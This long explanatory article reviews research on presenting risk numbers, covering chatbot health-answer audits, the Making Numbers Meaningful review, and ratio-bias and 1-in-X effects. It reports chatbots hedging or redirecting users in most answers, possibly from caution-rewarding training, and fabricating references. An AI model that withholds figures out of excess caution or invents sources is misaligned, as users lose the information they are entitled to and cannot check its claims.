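# How AI assistants should present risk numbers so that people understand them

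## What a risk number has to say, and what counts as understanding it

Risk communication is the practice of telling people how likely a harm or benefit is, and the field of research that tests ways of doing it. For decades, this communication took place through leaflets, drug labels, talks with doctors and decision aids, which are booklets or web pages that set out a patient's options. People can now also get risk information from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which are built on large language models and answer questions in conversation. Someone who asks an assistant about a side effect, an investment loss or an accident may get a percentage, a frequency such as "1 in 20", or only a word such as "rare". People can form different impressions of the same probability depending on which form they read.

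Many people use AI assistants for health advice. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to the medical journal editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of US adults said they had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 28% of adults ever use chatbots to get health information quickly, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 20% to help understand lab results. Yet when YouGov asked Americans where they turn first for health information, only 8% named AI tools, against 24% for search engines. Guskin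 and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report that 49% of adults have used a chatbot for any purpose, up from 33% in 2024. These percentages are compatible because each measures a different behaviour. The health polls do not cover questions about savings, loans or insurance.

### What "a 10% risk" leaves out

If an assistant says that a medicine carries "a 10% risk", the reader cannot use the number, because it could refer to a passing headache or a stay in hospital. The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Epidemiologists use it to mean the chance of an event, while environmental scientists use it to mean the hazard multiplied by its probability. For this reason, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) uses "probability" instead. People who ask about a side effect usually want the chance,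 but they also need to know which event it refers to.

People also need to know which group of people or events a probability describes, called its reference class. A rate from a trial of patients in their sixties may be quite different from the rate for healthy 30-year-olds. No person has a single correct reference class. A 30-year-old woman who smokes and has a family history of stroke belongs to several groups, each with its own rate. An assistant that knows these facts can pick a narrower class, though there will usually be less data for it.

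A risk number also needs a time period. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, so a reader who mistakes a ten-year figure for a yearly one overestimates the risk roughly tenfold. An absolute risk is the chance that a stated event happens to someone in a stated group within a stated time, so an answer has to name all three.

An absolute risk on its own does not tell the reader what the medicine changes. In this invented example, 8 in 100 similar people who do not take the medicine get the same headaches in the same year. That 8% is the base rate, which is how common an event or condition is before considering a treatment or test result. The medicine then accounts for 2 extra cases in every 100 people, or 2 percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. "The risk rises by 2%" would be ambiguous, because it could also mean 2% of 8%, which is 0.16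 percentage points. A usable version of the original answer would be: "Of 100 adults like you who take this medicine for a year, about 10 will get headaches. Of 100 who do not take it, about 8 will."

The 100 in that sentence is the denominator, the total that the cases are counted out of, and people can misread it. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a randomised trial of "fact boxes" (short tables of a treatment's benefits and harms), some participants mistook the denominator for the size of the study. They thought that only 100 people had taken part in the medical research, or 1,000 in the version about flu. Participants also wanted to know more about the source and quality of the evidence, which a rate alone does not provide.

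### What researchers measure

Readers also differ in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Some may therefore not understand a statement even when it is complete and correct, so the correctness of a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to what its user has learned. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes a trial in which chatbots working alone reached 95% diagnostic accuracy on a set of medical scenarios, while members of the public who used chatbots for the same scenarios identified the condition in only 35% of cases. The trial tested older models than today's, and it concerned diagnoses rather than probabilities.

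"Understanding" covers several things that researchers measure separately. The table follows the scheme in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) and its companion article. The last column gives the number of experimental findings the two articles collected for the simplest case, reading a single probability.

| Outcome | What the participant does | Findings |
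|---|---|---|
| Identification or recall | Finds the number in the message, or remembers it later | 91 |
| Contrast | Picks the largest or smallest of several probabilities | 59 |
| Categorisation | Says which labelled band, such as "elevated", a number falls in | 19 |
| Computation | Converts a percentage into a number out of 100, for example | 49 |
| Perceptions or feelings | Rates how large the chance seems, or how worrying | 282 |
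| Intention or behaviour | Says what they plan to do, or does it | 67 |
| Trust | Rates how credible the information is | 16 |
| Preference | Says which format they like or find helpful | 86 |
| Discrimination | Distinguishes between different levels of probability | 14 |

A tenth outcome, how effective a treatment seems, comes in when people judge a difference between two risks.

The first four rows have right answers, but how large a risk feels does not. Ancker and colleagues say explicitly that their evidence on perceptions does not address accuracy. A format that raises perceived risk has not necessarily misled anyone, because readers may have been taking the danger too lightly before. Such an experiment does show that two ways of writing the same probability leave people with different impressions, so something other than the size of the risk is affecting them. Much more of the research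 concerns feelings and perceptions (282 of the 683 findings) than intentions and actual behaviour (67 combined). Ancker and colleagues add that many of the studies measured a short-term response rather than what people did later.

A format such as "heart age" can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. Some risk calculators express a person's chance of cardiovascular disease as an age, so a 50-year-old at high risk might have a heart age of 60. Bonner, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Is the "heart age" concept helpful or harmful*, tested this format online with 570 Australians aged 45 to 64 who were not taking medication for cardiovascular disease. Participants saw either a heart age or the absolute risk of a cardiovascular event within five years, as text alone or with a bar or line graph. Two weeks later, 32% of the heart-age group recalled their result correctly, compared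 with 16% of the absolute-risk group.

Participants remembered heart age about twice as often as absolute risk. But 94% of participants had a low five-year risk, and among low-risk people, 47% of those who saw a heart age thought they were in a higher risk category, compared with 23% of those who saw the absolute risk. Participants also found heart age less credible, and it did no more than absolute risk to change their lifestyle intentions or behaviour. The pattern held across levels of numeracy. Bonner and colleagues concluded that the five-year figure may be the better way to explain the risk, but noted that a consultation with a doctor could produce different results from a web page. A later systematic review, Bonner et al. (2021), likewise found little evidence that heart age motivates people to change their habits more than absolute risk does, though every randomised trial it covered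 had some risk of bias.

Warnings about chatbots can also change one outcome without improving another. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people, in which some saw only a generic disclaimer and the others read cards describing specific risks of using language models for health information. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, which is arguably what a user most needs to know.

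### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

With so many outcomes to consider, experts can easily disagree about which format is "best" and each cite good experiments. For years the main guidance came from panels. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, which advises people who write decision aids, had fourteen experts prepare the primer *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*. They worked by consensus because they judged the literature too vast for a systematic review. Nine experts prepared the 2021 update, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues). Even this update was only a narrative review of selected topics, according to *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025).

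The Making Numbers Meaningful team looked for experiments that compared at least two ways of presenting the same health-related number to patients or other lay people and measured the result quantitatively. They searched seven databases and went through four journals by hand. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, which analyses a subset of these studies, dates the last search update to 10 September 2020. The team found 316 articles on probabilities. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports 1,119 separate findings from them.

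The review uses the finding, rather than the study, as its unit. A finding combines a task, a comparison of formats and an outcome. The task is what the reader has to do with the numbers, which may be to take in a single probability, judge the difference between two, combine several (such as a drug's benefits and harms) or follow a trend over time. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker give the example of a study that compares percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small figures with the affected cases coloured). Three formats make three pairs, so if the study measures recall, contrast and treatment choice for each pair, it yields nine findings. Separating them prevents a result about memory from being mistaken for a result about choice.

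Grading took two steps. Two expert reviewers, usually Ancker and Zikmund-Fisher themselves, first gave each finding a credibility score from 1 to 10, weighing such things as sample size, statistical methods, the quality of the measures and the study's risk of bias. A score of 7 or more counted as high and 4.5 to 6.5 as moderate; findings at 4 or below played no part in the conclusions. The team then grouped the findings that addressed the same question and graded the group:

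- Strong evidence requires at least two findings, either all of high credibility or a mix of high and moderate, that agree closely.
- Moderate evidence means close agreement among findings of moderate credibility, or looser agreement among moderate-to-high ones.
- Weak evidence means looser agreement among moderate findings, or a single finding of high credibility.
- Evidence is insufficient if there is too little of it, or if significant results point in opposite directions.

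It is easy to read too much into these labels. "Strong" means that good studies agree. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it can apply even when the format made no difference. "Weak" may describe a sound experiment that nobody has repeated. Ancker and colleagues rate the heart-age recall result as highly credible, for example, but the evidence is still graded weak because it is a single finding. The credibility scores are also holistic judgements that another pair of experts might have made differently, although the team has published its data so that others can check.

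The review's overall conclusion is that no format is best for every purpose. For example, relative differences make a treatment seem more effective, while absolute probabilities help people calculate correctly. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker therefore decline to call a message good or bad until they know what the communicator is trying to achieve. The US public health agency CDC, summarising an earlier paper by the team, asks, "Effective at what?" Still, when Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues checked the review against 35 recommendations in the 2021 IPDAS papers, they found strong support for several, weak or incomplete support for others, and no evidence that contradicted any.

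The review's limits matter as much for AI assistants as its grades. It covers only health, so applying a result to investments or road accidents takes an argument or a separate experiment. It excludes studies of doctors and other professionals, as well as purely qualitative research. In *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, the team acknowledges that its rules also excluded many high-quality human factors studies, which examine how people use tools and displays. Schapira (2025), in *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication*, points to gaps in who took part. Some samples were patients in treatment, others were students, jury pools or online panels, and many languages and regions hardly appear. The original studies reported education, literacy and income so unevenly that the team could not test whether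 these change the effect of a format. Because the search ended in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, the review includes no tests of answers from present-day AI assistants.

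## Whether chatbots give the numbers a decision needs

A woman deciding whether to have a mammogram needs to know how many women like her die of breast cancer without screening, how many of those deaths screening prevents, how often it does harm, and how often a positive result is correct. A chatbot can write several fluent paragraphs about mammography without giving any of these figures. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) tested most directly whether chatbots supply them, in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*. They collected answers about breast and prostate cancer screening from three chatbots and scored them with two checklists.

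### What the checklists ask for

Stiftung Gesundheitswissen's *MAPPinfo* (2022), from a German health foundation, is a checklist of 19 criteria for brochures and websites about medical decisions. Four of the criteria concern numbers:

- how common the condition is, or how it develops without treatment
- the benefits of each option
- the harms of each option
- for a test, how many of its positive and negative results are wrong

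Benefits and harms must be given as absolute risks or absolute risk differences, not just in words such as "often" or "rarely". The figures should share one denominator unless the text points out the change. The manual's model example, from a brochure on bowel cancer screening, is that about 1 in 1,000 people who take a stool test every two years for ten years avoids dying of colorectal cancer as a result. Where nobody knows the figure, saying so explicitly is also acceptable.

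Kasper, Lühnen and colleagues (2023) validated the MAPPinfo checklist on 50 pieces of health information. Some of its criteria suit a brochure better than a chat, such as named authors, a funding source, a policy on conflicts of interest and a reproducible literature search. According to its manual, the checklist also cannot show whether a number is correct, and instead requires a traceable search.

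Rebitschek and colleagues therefore added their own checklist, ebmNucleus, which leaves out authorship and graphics. Six items account for 18 of its 27 points: whether the answer covers the benefits and harms that matter to patients, puts numbers on the benefits, puts numbers on the harms, says which group a probability refers to, describes the quality of the evidence, and explains what a test result means. To earn full marks on test results, an answer had to give something like the probability that a person with a positive result has the disease. For the facts, the raters relied on evidence summaries from 2022 by the Harding Center for Risk Literacy, the Potsdam institute that Rebitschek directs.

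### How three chatbots scored

In June and July 2024, the team sent 2,160 prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. The prompts covered six things a person needs to know before screening, each worded for three levels of knowledge. To find out about benefits, for example, the team asked for the advantage of screening in the least informed wording, a probability in the next and an absolute effect in the most informed. The team ran each prompt 20 times per chatbot because the same question can produce different answers.

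Better-informed prompts produced much better answers on ebmNucleus. The level of the prompt accounted for 75% of the variation in scores left after accounting for the other factors in the analysis, compared with 19% on the broader MAPPinfo. Yet even with the best prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini scored below half of the maximum, and Le Chat did only somewhat better. *Noch ein langer Weg* ("Still a long way to go"; Wilhelm and Rebitschek, 2026) reports that the answers rarely gave concrete figures for benefit and harm, and almost never mentioned sources, the state of the evidence or uncertainty. Even direct questions about specific benefits and harms mostly produced vague replies, many of them distorted or selectively positive.

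Few patients would think to ask for an absolute effect. In October 2024 the team therefore recruited 300 adults, roughly matched to the British population by age, sex and ethnicity, and let them question one of the three chatbots in their own words. Participants could send up to four prompts and sent three on average, with a median length of seven words. Without help, they got answers that scored about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus.

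A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw a short reminder called the OARS rule. It told them to find out their Options, the Advantages and Risks of each, and how likely these are ("Steady"). The reminder raised scores on both checklists, with no clear difference between the chatbots. But it accounted for only 4 to 5% of the remaining variation in scores, and the answers still fell well short of the standard. Prompts were only slightly longer with the reminder, averaging 8.2 words compared with 7.3 without it.

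The low scores partly reflect the task, which was to find out about screening in general. This invites broad questions such as "Tell me about breast cancer screening", and an answer that covers several kinds of test has less room for the benefits and harms of each. Rebitschek and colleagues note that the broad task affected 8 of the 38 points on MAPPinfo but 18 of the 27 on ebmNucleus, so the 13% score on ebmNucleus is a poor guide to how a chatbot would answer a specific question about mammography. Even if the chatbots earned none of the 8 MAPPinfo points for brochure-style criteria (authors, funding, conflicts of interest and search strategy), leaving those criteria out would raise their score only from 17% to about 22%.

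Scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. The first raters agreed only modestly, except on ebmNucleus in the second study, and a third rater settled their disagreements. The team did not test what participants learned from the answers.

### When the source already has the figures

A chatbot might leave out a figure because it doesn't have one. Ahamed, Ash and Matthews, in *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, tested what ChatGPT does when it is given the figures. For each of six procedures, ranging from ultrasound to chemotherapy, they uploaded a patient article from Harvard Health Publishing, a research paper with risk data, or both, and asked for an easy explanation of the risks for an average patient. The six research papers contained 30 figures that a summary could have used.

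When ChatGPT had only the research paper, it used none of its figures. The chemotherapy paper reports weakness in 95% of patients and fatigue in 90%, but ChatGPT wrote only that patients "may feel very tired or weak". It also gave no figures when the researchers uploaded both documents with the same prompt. The researchers then named both files in the prompt and told ChatGPT it could include useful details from the paper. With that prompt, it included 27 of the 30 figures and all 13 side effects missing from the patient articles. GPT-4 and GPT-5 behaved almost identically.

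This striking contrast comes from a single run of each condition per model, and a second person checked the coding only for chemotherapy. The dates are also unreliable, because the paper dates all its experiments to December 2024, months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The successful prompt differed from the standard one in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether naming the paper or permitting its use made the difference.

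A summary can repeat a figure from its source and still be incomplete as a risk message. Ahamed and colleagues counted "90% experience fatigue" as a success even if the summary did not say which patients, which drugs or what period the figure described. They did not test whether the summaries were clinically accurate or whether patients understood them.

### Right but incomplete

Other audits suggest that chatbots omit information more often than they get it wrong. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026) compared 225 chatbot answers with evidence summaries by medical information scientists, who are librarians trained to search the medical literature. Of the chatbot answers, 21% matched the human summary fully, 79% matched it in part, and only one disagreed with it entirely. Among the partial matches where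 the shared points agreed, the humans had added significantly more points than the chatbots. No clinician checked the human summaries, so a match doesn't establish that an answer was correct. Similarly, in *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer*, an expert rated 87.5% of a specialised chatbot's answers as correct, but only 69.2% as containing all the relevant information.

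An audit in BMJ Open found worse results. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers put 250 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to five chatbots in February 2025. They judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that a layperson who followed them could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. Answers to open-ended questions were much worse than answers to closed ones. However, the researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so the combined 50% probably overstates the rate for ordinary questions. The audit scored general accuracy and completeness, but not whether the answers included risk figures.

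Users may not notice when a chatbot's answer leaves out the numbers. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, 328 patients in the United States, Switzerland and Lebanon rated answers about radiation risk without knowing the source. On seven-point scales, they rated ChatGPT-3.5's answers higher than those from official institutions, by 0.70 points for satisfaction and 0.65 for trust. These ratings measure patients' opinions of the answers, and an answer can be reassuring and pleasant to read without stating a risk.

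### What tests of newer models add

Companies have since replaced all three models that Rebitschek and colleagues tested, and newer models do better on at least one related task. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared chatbot advice with all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades screening tests and other preventive care. In a typical question, an imaginary 70-year-old man who had smoked asked whether to be screened for an aortic aneurysm. The best model in 2025 matched the panel in 67% of cases, and the best in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, matched it in 88%. The three models tested in both years scored about the same each time, which suggests that the gain came from newer models and not from a change in the test.

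The models agreed with the panel least often where the panel had found too little evidence to make a recommendation, though the rate rose from 28% to 41%. This is a concern for risk questions, because the right answer is sometimes that nobody knows. Johnson and Gaissmaier used a language model to grade the answers, and they tested advice on what to do, not the figures behind it.

Two other 2026 tests also don't settle whether chatbots give the figures a decision needs. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined answers about a wrist injury and found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44, none of them from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* gave answers from ChatGPT 5.2 and four other chatbots a median of 91.7% for understandability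 but 0% for "actionability", in part because they offered no checklists or decision aids. Answers score higher for understandability if they use plain language and avoid unnecessary calculations, so an answer can score well without giving any risk figures.

| Test | Models | What it scored |
|---|---|---|
| Rebitschek and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2402 | Risk figures, evidence, transparency |
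| Ahamed and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-5 | Figures carried over from a source |
| Blasingame and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3, Copilot | Agreement with human evidence summaries |
| Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026 round | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and eight others | Agreement with official recommendations |
| *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* | ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity | Accuracy, transparency, readability |

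Only the first two tests in the table measured whether chatbots gave risk figures, and they used the oldest models and GPT-5. Models newer than even ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have since come out. The 17% and 13% therefore describe what people got in 2024 and may be too low for today's assistants. Better agreement with official advice makes higher percentages plausible, but it does not show that a current assistant will give an absolute risk without being asked.

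### Why the figures go missing

Short questions are the best-supported explanation, since Rebitschek and colleagues deliberately varied the prompts and the scores changed with them. A seven-word question rarely states the user's age or that they want a number. An assistant could ask for the missing details. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn tried this with an invented patient who thought she might be pregnant and mentioned only that she took "acne capsules". They asked two models what further information was needed. GPT-4o requested details of the medicine, which was isotretinoin, a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model specialised in medicine, did not. The test used a single scenario, and the researchers had to prompt the models to identify the missing details.

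Models may also leave out numbers because the texts they reproduce contain few. Much online health information falls short of evidence-based standards, and the Harvard Health article on chemotherapy lists fatigue, nausea and hair loss as things that "may" happen. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT dropped the figures even when its only document was a research paper full of them. The prompt in that experiment called for something easy to understand, and models may have learned to leave numbers out of plain language, though Ahamed and colleagues did not test this.

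Another possibility is that training rewards caution and so favors vague answers over definite ones. In Johnson and Gaissmaier's test, 98% of answers in 2025 and 85% in 2026 hedged or sent the user elsewhere for more information. Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that medical disclaimers became much less common between 2022 and 2025, and the chatbots in the BMJ Open audit refused only two of 250 questions and answered the rest confidently. However, a chatbot can drop its disclaimers and still avoid numbers. None of these studies compared versions of a model with and without cautious training, so the explanation remains a guess.

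Some answers contain invented or outdated figures. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Readers cannot check a figure when its reference is fabricated or missing. A genuine figure can also be out of date, because a model that cannot search the web can draw only on evidence that existed when its developer trained it.

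### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for invented and outdated figures. Before the model answers, software searches a chosen collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The answer can then give a current figure and link to the page it came from. Wilhelm and Rebitschek suggest connecting chatbots to clinical guidelines or the database of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.

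Restricting a chatbot to a fixed set of guidelines can work well for recommendations. *A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening* describes a trial with 50 people in which every recommendation matched the guidelines, and the chatbot's risk category agreed with an established risk score in 46 cases. But a guideline usually leads to one recommendation for a given patient, while a chatbot explaining risk has to choose several figures and say whom they describe.

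An assistant that has the right document may also fail to give the user its figures, as ChatGPT's 0 out of 30 shows. A developer can include Ahamed and colleagues' added instruction in the assistant's standing instructions, so that users don't have to think of it. Such an instruction could also require the reference class, the time period and the risk without treatment. But if the source gives only a percentage reduction, or describes patients much older than the user, even an accurately retrieved figure will not answer the question.

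A chatbot can have the correct probability and still describe it in the wrong words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how language models explain likelihood and uncertainty in ordinary language. The models were generally consistent, but their wording did not match the probabilities well, especially for uncertainty. The paper concludes that supplying better statistics is not enough and that developers also need to work on how models put probabilities into words.

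Some risks, such as the cancer risk from a CT scan, have no settled figure in any source. *Communicating radiation risk in healthcare* puts a CT scan at roughly 5 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose), compared with 2 to 3 millisieverts a year from natural background radiation. Scientists still dispute whether doses below 100 millisieverts cause cancer. Many risk estimates are extrapolated from people who received much higher doses, such as atomic bomb survivors, on the assumption that any dose carries some risk. An assistant with access to good sources can give the dose, the comparison with background radiation and the estimated risk, but it also has to explain that the estimate depends on this assumption.

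## Writing a single risk: percentages, "1 in X" and the choice of denominator

An assistant can write the same probability in several ways. If a medicine gives one user in ten a headache, the risk can be written as 10%, 10 in 100 or 1 in 10. "10 in 100" is a fixed-denominator frequency, whose denominator is always a power of ten, such as 100 or 1,000. "1 in 10" is in the 1-in-X format, which keeps the numerator at 1 and changes the denominator to fit the risk. The three are equal, but people do not always react to them in the same way.

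Psychologists have described two effects that seem to contradict each other. Ratio bias is the tendency to judge a chance as larger when it is written with larger numbers, so 10 in 100 should feel larger than 1 in 10. In the 1-in-X effect, people feel that 1 in 10 is larger than 10 in 100.

### Ratio bias in the urn experiments

The classic ratio-bias experiments use two containers of marbles or jellybeans. One holds 10, of which 1 is red, and the other holds 100, of which 9 are red. Participants choose a container, draw without looking and win if they draw red. The small container gives a 10% chance of winning and the large one 9%, yet when Denes-Raj and Epstein offered this choice in 1994, 61% of participants preferred the large container. With only 7 red in the large container, 40% still preferred it. *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007) reports these figures,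 along with an earlier experiment by Kirkpatrick and Epstein in which the chances were equal, at 1 in 10 and 10 in 100. A winning draw paid $8, and many participants paid 10 cents to draw from the large container, which cut their average return from 80 cents to 70 cents.

Epstein explains this by proposing that people process information with two systems at once. The experiential system is fast, automatic and closely tied to emotion, and it handles concrete things well, such as nine red marbles. The rational system is slow and deliberate, and it can work with abstractions such as rules and ratios. Someone can therefore know that 9% is less than 10% and still feel drawn to the nine marbles.

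Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory offers another explanation. According to this theory, people reason mostly from the gist of information, even when they remember the exact figures. Ratios are awkward because the cases in the numerator also belong to the denominator, just as the 9 red marbles are among the 100. People find such overlapping groups hard to keep apart, so they compare the numerators and give too little weight to the totals, an error called denominator neglect.

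*A methodological approach to ratio bias* (Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi, 2012) explains that the two theories make different predictions for high probabilities. If people choose between 9 winning tickets in 10 and 90 in 100, denominator neglect predicts that they will still prefer the 90. Epstein's theory adds that the experiential system grasps small numbers better than large ones. This strengthens the preference for the larger count at low probabilities but counteracts it at high ones, so the bias should disappear there. The difference hardly matters for most side effects and accidents, because their probabilities are low and both theories predict the same bias.

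### Real money and fairer questions

People also make careless mistakes. In the early experiments, the small container was always the better choice or an equally good one, so researchers could not tell carelessness from a preference for larger numbers. Dale and colleagues fixed this by making the large container the better choice half the time. Students at a US college played 300 rounds on a computer. The small container held 10 marbles, 1 to 4 of them red, and the large one held 100. The chance of drawing red was 1 to 3 percentage points higher or lower from the large container than from the small one.

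Students chose correctly 75.5% of the time when the large urn was better, but only 59% of the time when the small urn was better. Carelessness alone would have produced the same error rate in both cases, so the bias is real. But students also chose wrongly in about a quarter of the rounds where the bias should have helped them, so ordinary error probably accounts for some of the 61% in the original experiment.

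Some of the students earned 5 or 10 cents for each red marble they drew. Those who were paid in only one half of the session chose better in that half, but their bias towards the large urn did not shrink. In the groups whose pay stayed the same throughout, the bias fell with practice by about a third between the first and second halves, but overall accuracy did not improve. Even at 10 cents a marble, a perfect player could expect to earn only about 30 cents more over the whole session than someone choosing at random, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people choose when the stakes are high.

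Passerini and colleagues criticised the version with equal chances. Participants in that version read that, although the proportions were identical, they might feel that a win was less likely in one lottery than in the other. They then had to say which lottery felt more likely to produce a winning ticket, without "no preference" as a possible answer. With this wording, 45% of students who answered for themselves before the draw treated the lotteries as equal. When the researchers removed the suggestive sentence, 87% did, and with neutral questions and a "no preference" option as well, 90% did. In another of their experiments, adding the "no preference" option was enough to eliminate the bias.

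Much of the apparent preference for 10 in 100 over 1 in 10 may therefore come from how researchers asked the question. This criticism does not explain why people choose 9 in 100 over 1 in 10, where "no preference" would be wrong, and it does not apply to the experiment by Dale and colleagues, in which one urn was always better.

### Ratio bias in health risks

Yamagishi (1997) asked people to rate the risk from well-known causes of death, giving the rates as deaths per 100 people or per 10,000. According to Passerini and colleagues, participants consistently rated the risk higher when the rate was per 10,000, whatever the percentage. Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2006) found the same bias when people chose between medical treatments that carried a chance of death. Bonner and Newell (2008) compared "100 people die from cancer every day" with the equivalent 36,500 a year. The yearly figure generally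 seemed riskier, but a third of participants showed the opposite pattern.

In the Making Numbers Meaningful review, Ancker and colleagues collected nine findings on how changing the denominator affects perceived risk or worry, and rated the evidence insufficient because the findings conflict. Yamagishi's two experiments support denominator neglect. Five other findings compared rates with different denominators, and only one showed a difference. In another experiment, larger denominators in icon arrays increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two common ones.

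In one experiment, putting the denominator in bold red type made no difference to how large the risk seemed, though it should have helped if people simply overlook the denominator. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence on highlighting as weak, but what there is gives an assistant little reason to expect bold type to help.

### The 1-in-X effect

The evidence is stronger for the 1-in-X effect, in which people judge a risk to be larger, or worry about it more, when they read it as 1 in X. Ancker and colleagues reviewed 22 findings that compared 1-in-X with other formats, and they graded the evidence as strong. Sixteen of the findings showed the effect, though two of those showed it only at some probability levels or after participants had been put in a particular emotional state. The other six showed no effect.

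Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2017), in *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using “1-in-X” ratios*, summarise earlier experiments in which writing a risk as "1 in X" changed how large people thought it was. The effect occurs in several countries and among pregnant women waiting for prenatal screening, and people with high numeracy or more education are just as prone to it. An assistant therefore cannot assume that a user who is good with numbers will read "1 in 10" and "10%" as equally large.

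The effect is moderate, at 0.42 standard deviations in an earlier meta-analysis. Sirota and colleagues translate this to mean that about one in seven people who read a risk as "1 in X" give a higher estimate than they would have given with the other frequency format.

The 1-in-X format seems to make people's estimates less accurate. In a meta-analysis of four experiments that Sirota and colleagues cite, people who read a risk as 1 in X overestimated it more than people who read the same risk with a larger numerator. The format can also affect decisions. In one study, participants who read the risk of catching a disease in another country as 1 in X were more likely to cancel a trip there. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence on intentions and behaviour as moderate, based on three findings, two of which showed an effect.

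### How both effects could be real

The two bodies of research differ most obviously in the task. In the urn experiments, people see two ratios side by side and can compare nine chances to win with one. In most 1-in-X experiments, people judge a single risk, so they have no second numerator to compare, and the 1 may have a different effect. Whether the outcome is good or bad does not seem to explain the contradiction, because the 1-in-X effect also appears when people judge the chance of winning a lottery.

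But an experiment by Miller, Turnbull and McFarland (1989) does not fit this explanation. Participants read about a child who loves chocolate-chip cookies and draws one from a jar, supposedly without looking. The jar held either 1 chocolate-chip cookie and 19 oatmeal cookies, or 10 and 190. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare the jars. Those who read about the smaller jar were more suspicious that the child had peeked, even though the chance of drawing a chocolate-chip cookie without looking was the same for both jars. This is ratio bias in a judgement of a single case. One possible reason is that participants were judging something that had already happened, and an honest lucky draw is easier to imagine when the jar holds ten chocolate-chip cookies.

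The 1-in-X effect may instead come from the 1 in the numerator, not the size of the denominator, and Sirota and colleagues report evidence for this. That would explain why 1 in 10 can feel larger than 10 in 100 even though changing from one large denominator to another often makes no difference. They suggest that people may associate the format with the very small chances and severe outcomes it often describes. Since people tend to give both too much weight, they may overestimate any risk in this format, even a fairly common one. Nobody had tested this idea when Sirota and colleagues proposed it.

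A study could separate these explanations by having people rate 1 in 10, 10 in 100 and 100 in 1,000 one at a time, and then choose between them side by side. For now, the 1-in-X research is the better guide for answers that give a single risk, because its task is closer to what the user does. The urn research matters more when an answer lists several risks with different denominators, because the reader can then compare the wrong numbers.

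### Percentages, frequencies and matching denominators

The table shows how the Making Numbers Meaningful review grades the main choices. The numbers in brackets are the findings behind each grade.

| Choice | Outcome | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in X or another number format | Perceived risk and worry | Higher with 1 in X | Strong (22) |
| 1 in X or another number format | Intention or behaviour | Stronger effect with 1 in X | Moderate (3) |
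| Percentage or fixed-denominator frequency | Perceived risk | No difference | Strong (6) |
| Larger or smaller denominator | Perceived risk and worry | Conflicting | Insufficient (9) |
| Same or different denominators | Calculation | Better with the same denominator | Strong (4) |
| Fixed denominator or 1 in X | Picking the larger or smaller risk | Better with a fixed denominator | Weak (4) |
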